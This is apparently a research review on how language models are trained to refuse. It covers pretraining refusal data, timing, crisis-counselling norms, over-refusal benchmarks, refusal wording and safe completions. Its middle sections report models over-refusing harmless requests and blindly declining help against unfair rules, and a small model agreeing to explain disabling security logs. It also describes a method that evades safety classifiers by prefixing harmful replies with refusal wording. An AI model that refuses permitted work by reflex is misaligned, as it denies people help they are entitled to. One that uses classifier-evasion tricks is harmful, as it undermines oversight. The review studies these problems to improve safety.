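Adding refusals cut the share of harmful requests answered from 33.6% to 25.1%. Raw web text must contain some human refusals, yet the model trained on it answered 38.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. Whatever the model learned from those refusals didn't last, either because it was too weak or because the refusals were too rare. A collection of human refusals as large as RefuseWeb might have worked equally well, but nobody tried one.

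Moral education, in the last row, lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusals did, although the paper says it "brings the largest gain". The rate was lowest after this step because the model already had the benefit of the earlier ones. The moral-education text was also rewritten from the refusal dialogues, so to find out whether such text works better than refusals, the researchers would have needed to train a model on the moral text without the dialogues.

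Maini and colleagues also report a much larger fall, from 38.8% to 8.4%, for their complete method, which includes a further technique. They inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the tag near such material. When the finished model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam drops the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The improvement from this technique can't be attributed to the refusals.

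### When to introduce the examples

Refusals written by people are scattered through web text, but a developer that produces its own refusal examples can choose when a model sees them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether the timing matters. They used the same kinds of data and model size as Maini and colleagues. Some models received the rewritten pages, refusals and moral-education text from the beginning. The others started on safe pages only and received this material after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all.

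With ordinary text generation, the models that first received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, both before and after post-training. After further training on mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best, with the strongest result at about 20%. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn which material goes with the warning tag. But when the researchers attacked the models with optimised strings of text, starting at 20% or 60% gave better protection, even with SafeBeam.

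Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, because it may pick up only shallow rules if it trains on safety data too early. They haven't tested this explanation. Models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. They reply that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

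The safety data seems to reduce general ability only slightly, if at all. In Sam and colleagues' study, the model that received it from the start averaged 37.2% on tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 36.1% for the model that never received it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), however, found a small loss of ability from safety data in the final part of pretraining. Neither result isolates the effect of refusals in pretraining. Sam and colleagues, for example, always added refusals together with rewritten pages.

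### Human norms in manufactured refusals

A developer can also write new examples that follow a human profession's norms for refusing. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) does this with methods that psychologists and crisis workers use in short, urgent conversations. For suicide and self-harm, it draws on psychological first aid and safety planning, in which a person in crisis prepares steps for staying safe. For drug use, it uses motivational interviewing, which encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

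They applied these methods to five kinds of request: suicide and self-harm, drug use, weapons, violence, and sexual crimes. Each refusal is clear but supportive, suggests a small step to calm the situation or help the person cope, names a source of help, and ends with a few kind words. These steps give a model something close to a script, which a professional code of conduct does not provide.

The researchers wrote 14 example replies by hand, and an expert in psychology reviewed them. The researchers matched these replies to 8,019 harmful prompts from existing safety datasets, an average of 573 prompts per reply. A language model wrote only the reasoning before each reply. The refusals are still synthetic, because they were written for training, but both the norms and the wording came from people.

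Barmina and colleagues tried two ways of teaching this style to Qwen 3.5 27B, an assistant that already refused most harmful requests. They described the style in a long instruction with two examples for each kind of request, and separately trained the model on the matched prompts and replies. They tested both methods on 500 new prompts, and another model scored the answers for refusal, psychological grounding, referral to outside help, and relevance.

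| Version | Refused | Referred to outside help | Relevance, out of 5 | Overall score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| With the instruction | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| After training | 100% | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The instruction worked better overall than training because it let the model adapt its advice to each person. After training, the model refused every time but often gave a generic crisis reply, and it sometimes treated a victim or witness as someone planning violence. These errors are unsurprising because the training data had only 14 replies for more than 8,000 different situations.

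The trained model also did badly on XSTest, which lies outside this material and is the set of paired safe and unsafe prompts that Wang and colleagues used with Olmo 3. It refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model. But on SORRY-Bench it complied with none of the harmful requests, while the original model complied with 17%. Different models scored the two tests, which may explain part of this contrast. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training data needs more variety.

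The instruction led to more refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts than a simple instruction to be helpful did (78.5%, up from 63%), but it also led to more refusals of the safe ones (24%, up from 12.4%).

These results suggest that human norms are more useful than a small set of human-written replies. A model that could already refuse was able to apply a written account of good practice to thousands of situations, but copying 14 good replies made it rigid. A larger and more varied set might avoid this problem. It could be drawn from records of real crisis conversations, but these are at least as private as a pharmacist's notes. It is also unclear whether the supportive style helps people in distress, because a model scored the replies and the researchers did not test them on users.

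## What manufactured refusals cost

The RefuseWeb experiments showed that synthetic refusals reduce harmful answers, but they also have side effects. Models decline harmless requests, learn set phrases instead of reasons, and apply rules regardless of whether the rules are fair. Some of these problems come from how developers produce the refusals, but others would probably appear with refusals from any source, including human text.

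### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) mentions a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that declines to answer has probably reacted to the word "shoplifting" rather than to the request.

In August 2026, Jordan gave 5,914 harmless prompts from eight test sets to six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Two language models from other companies judged each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both classified it as one.

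| Test set | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate among the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0% | 1.3% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| JailbreakBench (harmless part) | 100 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

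The models now answer almost everything in older sets such as XSTest and OKTest. Developers may have fixed the mistakes that these sets test for, or the models may have seen the prompts in training, since the sets are public. The newer sets target prompts that models get wrong, so the 45% refusal rate on FalseReject doesn't mean that ordinary users are refused nearly half the time.

The figures also depend on how researchers count refusals. Over the whole survey, which included harmful prompts, the judges found a refusal rate of 20.9% for GPT-5 mini. A search for stock phrases would have put it at 32.8%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search would have found 7.0% instead of the judges' 11.5%, because the model words its refusals more conversationally.

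Some refusals come from a filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts before or during Opus 5's reply, and the model declined another 6.2%. Better refusals in the training data would not change the filter's blocks, which make up nearly three quarters of the total.

Over-refusal seems to be a general side effect of refusal training. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, in which models with higher safety scores usually also declined more harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.89). People make the same mistake. Some pharmacy staff, for example, wrongly told 17-year-old callers that they couldn't have emergency contraception.

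Models that refuse harmful prompts equally often can differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. In Jordan's survey, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused 97.4% of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT set, but GPT-5 mini refused 37% of FalseReject's harmless prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 27%.

### Learning the formula instead of the reason

The wording of the training refusals may be one cause of such differences. *Refuse without Refusal* reports an experiment on four base models, each trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 safety examples. The researchers split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale. They then had a language model rewrite the refusals in several forms, keeping the requests the same.

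One pair of test questions asks how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B declined both after training on refusals that opened with a stock statement, but when trained on rationales alone, it said that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous and explained how to inflate the balloon.

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on two sets of harmless lookalikes (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

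| Form of the training refusals | Harmless requests answered (XSTest / OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Rationale, with the statement at the end | 60% / 54% | 2% / 4% |
| Stock statement alone | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Vague rationale ("this kind of behavior is illegal") | 66% / 60% | 3% / 2% |
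| Rationale that names the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal") | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

Dropping the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and naming the act reduced it further, but safety fell slightly. Mistral-7B, for example, answered none of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct after training on both statements and rationales, but answered 6% after training on rationales alone and 8% when the rationales named the act. On four tests that included disguised or adversarial requests, training on rationales alone worked about as well as training on both, and training on stock statements alone worked worse.

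Adding a rationale after a stock refusal statement did not help. This makes sense because the model writes one word at a time, so a rationale that follows "I'm sorry, but I cannot" comes after the decision to refuse. The researchers also examined which words in harmless XSTest prompts most affected the start of the reply. After training on the full refusals, the most influential words were alarming ones in 61% of the prompts they inspected, and words that conveyed the meaning of the request in only 9%. After training on rationales alone, words that conveyed the meaning were the most influential in 99%.

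Much of the damage seems to come from the uniform wording. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, almost as few as with the stock refusal. When they replaced the single refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones, the share it answered rose from 39% to 55%.

They also tried adding the stock statement only to training refusals for requests containing one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88% with rationales alone. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. The results for "money" are less clear, because the share fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word.

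These models over-refuse far more than commercial models, which train on much more data, so the percentages don't apply to commercial models. A language model also rewrote every refusal in the experiment, so none were human-written. The experiment shows that developers can make synthetic refusals better or worse by changing their form.

Human refusals might have an advantage here, because people vary their wording and those whom Rossi and colleagues filmed usually gave a reason without an explicit "no". But a reason such as "I'm busy" wouldn't help a model tell a request about a house from one about a balloon. Reasons that name the act produced the best results, and people seldom gave those in the studies of conversation.

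### Safety classifiers and the wording of refusals

Uniform refusals also affect safety classifiers, the models developers use to check whether a reply is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets for training these classifiers. In one, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmful". In the other, 114 of 19,750 (0.6%) were.

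The imbalance in such data arises because developers often have a safety-trained model write the harmless replies, many of which are refusals, and a model without safety training write the harmful ones. A classifier can then do well in training by treating refusal language as a sign of safety. But models sometimes say they won't help and then help anyway, so a reply that contains a refusal can still be harmful.

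Feng and colleagues tested this by adding refusal wording to harmful replies while leaving the harmful content in place. When the wording came at the beginning, the most affected classifier changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the harmful replies in one test set. Unrelated sentences had this effect on fewer than 1%. A developer that uses such a classifier to filter training data could let through harmful answers that include an apology.

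More varied synthetic text seems to reduce the problem. A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 additional safe replies written by a language model, among them explanations of harm, offers of other help and changes of subject as well as direct refusals. Two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it wrongly changed their verdicts for only about 5% of the harmful replies, close to the rate for unrelated sentences. The classifiers differ in other ways, so the extra replies may not fully explain the result.

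Human refusals could teach the same shortcut if nearly all of them were harmless. Forums probably contain more mixed replies, in which someone advises against a plan and then explains how to carry it out. These would weaken the link between refusal wording and safety. A developer could also generate mixed replies and label them as harmful.

### Requests that the examples fail to stop

A model may comply with a request even when its training data includes refusals of that request. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a small Tamil-English model that they trained from scratch. An early version, which they opened to the public for four days, agreed to explain how to turn off the security logs on an office laptop in order to take files, even though its training data had 47 refusals for that scenario.

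The final version was also trained on refusal examples for this scenario, and it also agreed, but the Windows menu steps it listed don't exist. It agreed to help a student use a phone unnoticed in an exam too, and gave advice that wouldn't work. Kumaresan and colleagues conclude that safety examples in training data are not evidence of safe behaviour. They did not run a full safety evaluation of the model, so its refusal rate is unknown.

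It is hard to blame the failure on synthetic data alone. A hundred synthetic refusals were enough to make An and colleagues' models much stricter, but those base models were stronger and had probably learned more about harm in pretraining. Agaram's base model was pretrained on much less text and scored at or near chance on knowledge tests. It may have learned too little in pretraining for its 47 refusals to have much effect, or the far more numerous examples of helping may have outweighed them.

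Human text would not provide better coverage, since few people have written down a refusal to help someone switch off an office laptop's security logs. A developer that discovers a gap can generate more refusals to fill it, though Agaram's example suggests this doesn't always work.

### Unfair rules

People who decline to help break a rule can consider whether the rule is fair. Pattison and colleagues tested whether models do this. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help evading the rules of governments, employers, landlords and other authorities. In most requests, the rule or its use was clearly flawed, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied.

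The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. The models gave usable help with 4% of the control cases and 25% of the others. They declined the remaining 75%, which the researchers call "blind refusal". The models still declined 60% of the cases in which helping required no dangerous knowledge, so danger explains only part of the behaviour.

The word "blind" is slightly too strong, because the models did respond to the difference between fair and unfair rules. Where no dangerous knowledge was involved, they helped users evade unfair rules about 33 percentage points more often than fair ones. They also discussed what was wrong with the rule in more than half of their refusals. That share is probably an overestimate, since the model that judged the replies found such discussion more often than human reviewers did.

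Models from different developers helped at very different rates. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8% to 11% of the requests that deserved help. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the control cases, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the cases apart.

An assistant has good reason to be careful here, because it has only the user's account, and a tenant who calls a rule discriminatory may be mistaken. Pattison and colleagues made the relevant facts clear in their requests, but in real life an assistant can rarely check such facts. The researchers also counted a reply as declining if it suggested a complaint or a lawyer without helping the user evade the rule, though for some tenants that would be the better advice.

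Human text might teach a model to help more with requests about unjust rules. The researchers based their categories partly on such requests on Reddit, where employees and homeowners exchange advice about getting around these rules. They worry that people will stop adding to this advice if they take their questions to chatbots that decline to answer. Librarians would probably also help, given the codes and field tests, although forum moderators usually enforce a rule without debating whether it is fair.

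The study can't establish whether synthetic refusals cause the behaviour, because developers keep most of their training data secret. It seems plausible that they contribute, because a developer can easily turn a list of forbidden topics into thousands of refusals. An example that depends on whether a curfew or a fine is fair takes more thought to write, and people will disagree about the right answer.

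### Another company's policy

A developer that trains on another company's refusals may also copy its decisions about what to refuse. This could be common, since language models wrote most of the refusals that von Recum and colleagues found in public datasets. Those refusals date from 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI adopted safe completions, so a developer that trains on them could be teaching a policy that OpenAI has since abandoned. Developers can also pick up such refusals by accident from chatbot text on the web.

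The evidence so far is mostly about wording and identity. The base version of Olmo 3 produced a refusal almost identical to GPT-4o's usual sentence. The early version of Agaram named OpenAI when users asked who had built it. Kumaresan and colleagues don't explain the mistake. They had mainly used openly available models to write Agaram's training replies, but its pretraining text included a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a dataset whose original answers came from an OpenAI model.

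Neither case shows that a model has inherited another company's policy on which requests to refuse. To test that, researchers could collect replies to the same requests from two models with different policies, such as GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, and train one copy of a base model on each set. If the copies then differed in which new requests they refused, in the same way as the two original models, they would have inherited the policies as well as the phrases.

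Human refusals also reflect policies. A model trained on a strict health forum could learn to decline questions that a doctor would answer. But refusals from many forums and professions would reflect many people's decisions, so no single company's policy would dominate.

### How users react to refusals

An unhelpful refusal can also put people off using an assistant. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied how users are affected by denials, whether these result from a model's technical limits or a developer's policy. Users may be unable to tell the two apart when both begin with "I cannot".

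In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people judged 3,840 replies and preferred partial compliance, in which the assistant gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. This held whether the person asking had good or bad motives. The nine language models in the study mostly refused, with or without an explanation, and the scoring models that developers use in training tended to score those refusals higher.

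Users' preferences are good evidence of what makes an assistant pleasant to use, but weaker evidence of what it should do, because the people an answer might harm don't get to rate it. Someone with bad motives would also rather receive some information than none. But if the general information is harmless, sharing it benefits the user.

Refusals can be unfriendly whether a person or a machine wrote the training examples. A human moderator's "Removed under rule 4" is as bare as anything a chatbot produces. Developers can change the style quickly, as the steep fall in apologies shows, so unfriendly wording is probably the easiest of these problems to fix.

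### Safe completions

Safe completion addresses several of these problems at once. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of older training with two versions of the question about igniting fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 model answered the technical version in full and refused one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", because it had learned to respond to how a request sounded.

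With safe completions, the reward for a reply is

r = h × s,

where h measures how helpful the reply is and s how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A clear refusal with useful alternatives counts as helpful too. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, a bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and step-by-step instructions 0.9 × 0 = 0. A broad overview of well-known methods, which the policy allows, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model therefore has a reason to look for the most useful reply that is still safe.

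OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who did not see the company's safety policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts that ChatGPT users had written about possibly illicit activities. The table also compares o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Share of comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
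|---|---|---|
| Test model, trained to comply or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to comply or refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, trained on safe completions | 90% | 56% |

Safe completions made replies much more helpful without making them less safe. The unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

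Some of the reported gains come partly from how they were measured. In a separate test with automatic graders, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the graders were instructed to give a bare refusal the lowest score. The human reviewers' preferences are better evidence, though OpenAI ran that study itself. In the controlled comparison, OpenAI also found slightly more unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illicit activities, and it believes most of the additional ones were minor.

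A language model given the developer's policy writes the training answers for safe completions, so these answers are as synthetic as the refusals they replace and don't restore a human precedent. The method also doesn't train a model to recognize unfair rules, because its safety score, s, measures only whether a reply follows the policy.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replies that explain a refusal and offer a safer alternative. Its own method adjusts a model's internal activity as the model writes, so that it still declines the same requests, but more constructively.

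### Harmless near misses

Some developers already generate harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and training on these reduces over-refusal more directly. If the data also includes answers to questions such as which garden plants could poison a dog, the word "poison" alone no longer predicts a refusal.

The single-word experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests why this should help, since models attach refusals to particular words. This approach doesn't help with unfair rules, because a tenant who asks how to evade one really is asking for help breaking it. For those rules, a developer would have to write pairs of requests that differ only in whether the rule deserves to be followed.

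### Consistency and inspection

The best argument for manufactured refusals is that human practice is uneven, as the pharmacy tests showed. Models are more predictable, though not perfectly so. When Jordan repeated harmless prompts that a model had refused, the model was inconsistent on between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, sometimes refusing and sometimes answering the same prompt. A looser count raised the range to between 22% and 35%.

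Manufactured refusals are also easier to inspect. Feng and colleagues could count the refusals in two large datasets and find the imbalance in their labels, which nobody could do for librarians' spoken refusals. But this helps only if someone inspects them. A language model, not a person, reviewed Agaram's training examples for users in crisis, and most commercial developers don't let outsiders see their data.

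People who ask a model for the same thing should get the same decision, but the wording should vary, because a fixed opening sentence makes the model worse at telling requests apart. Developers can do both by writing responses that follow a single policy but are phrased in many different ways.

Consistent decisions have a drawback when the policy is wrong. When a pharmacist misunderstands the law and refuses a sale, the customer can try another shop. An assistant that makes the same mistake turns away everyone who asks, and rival assistants may too if their developers trained them on its refusals.
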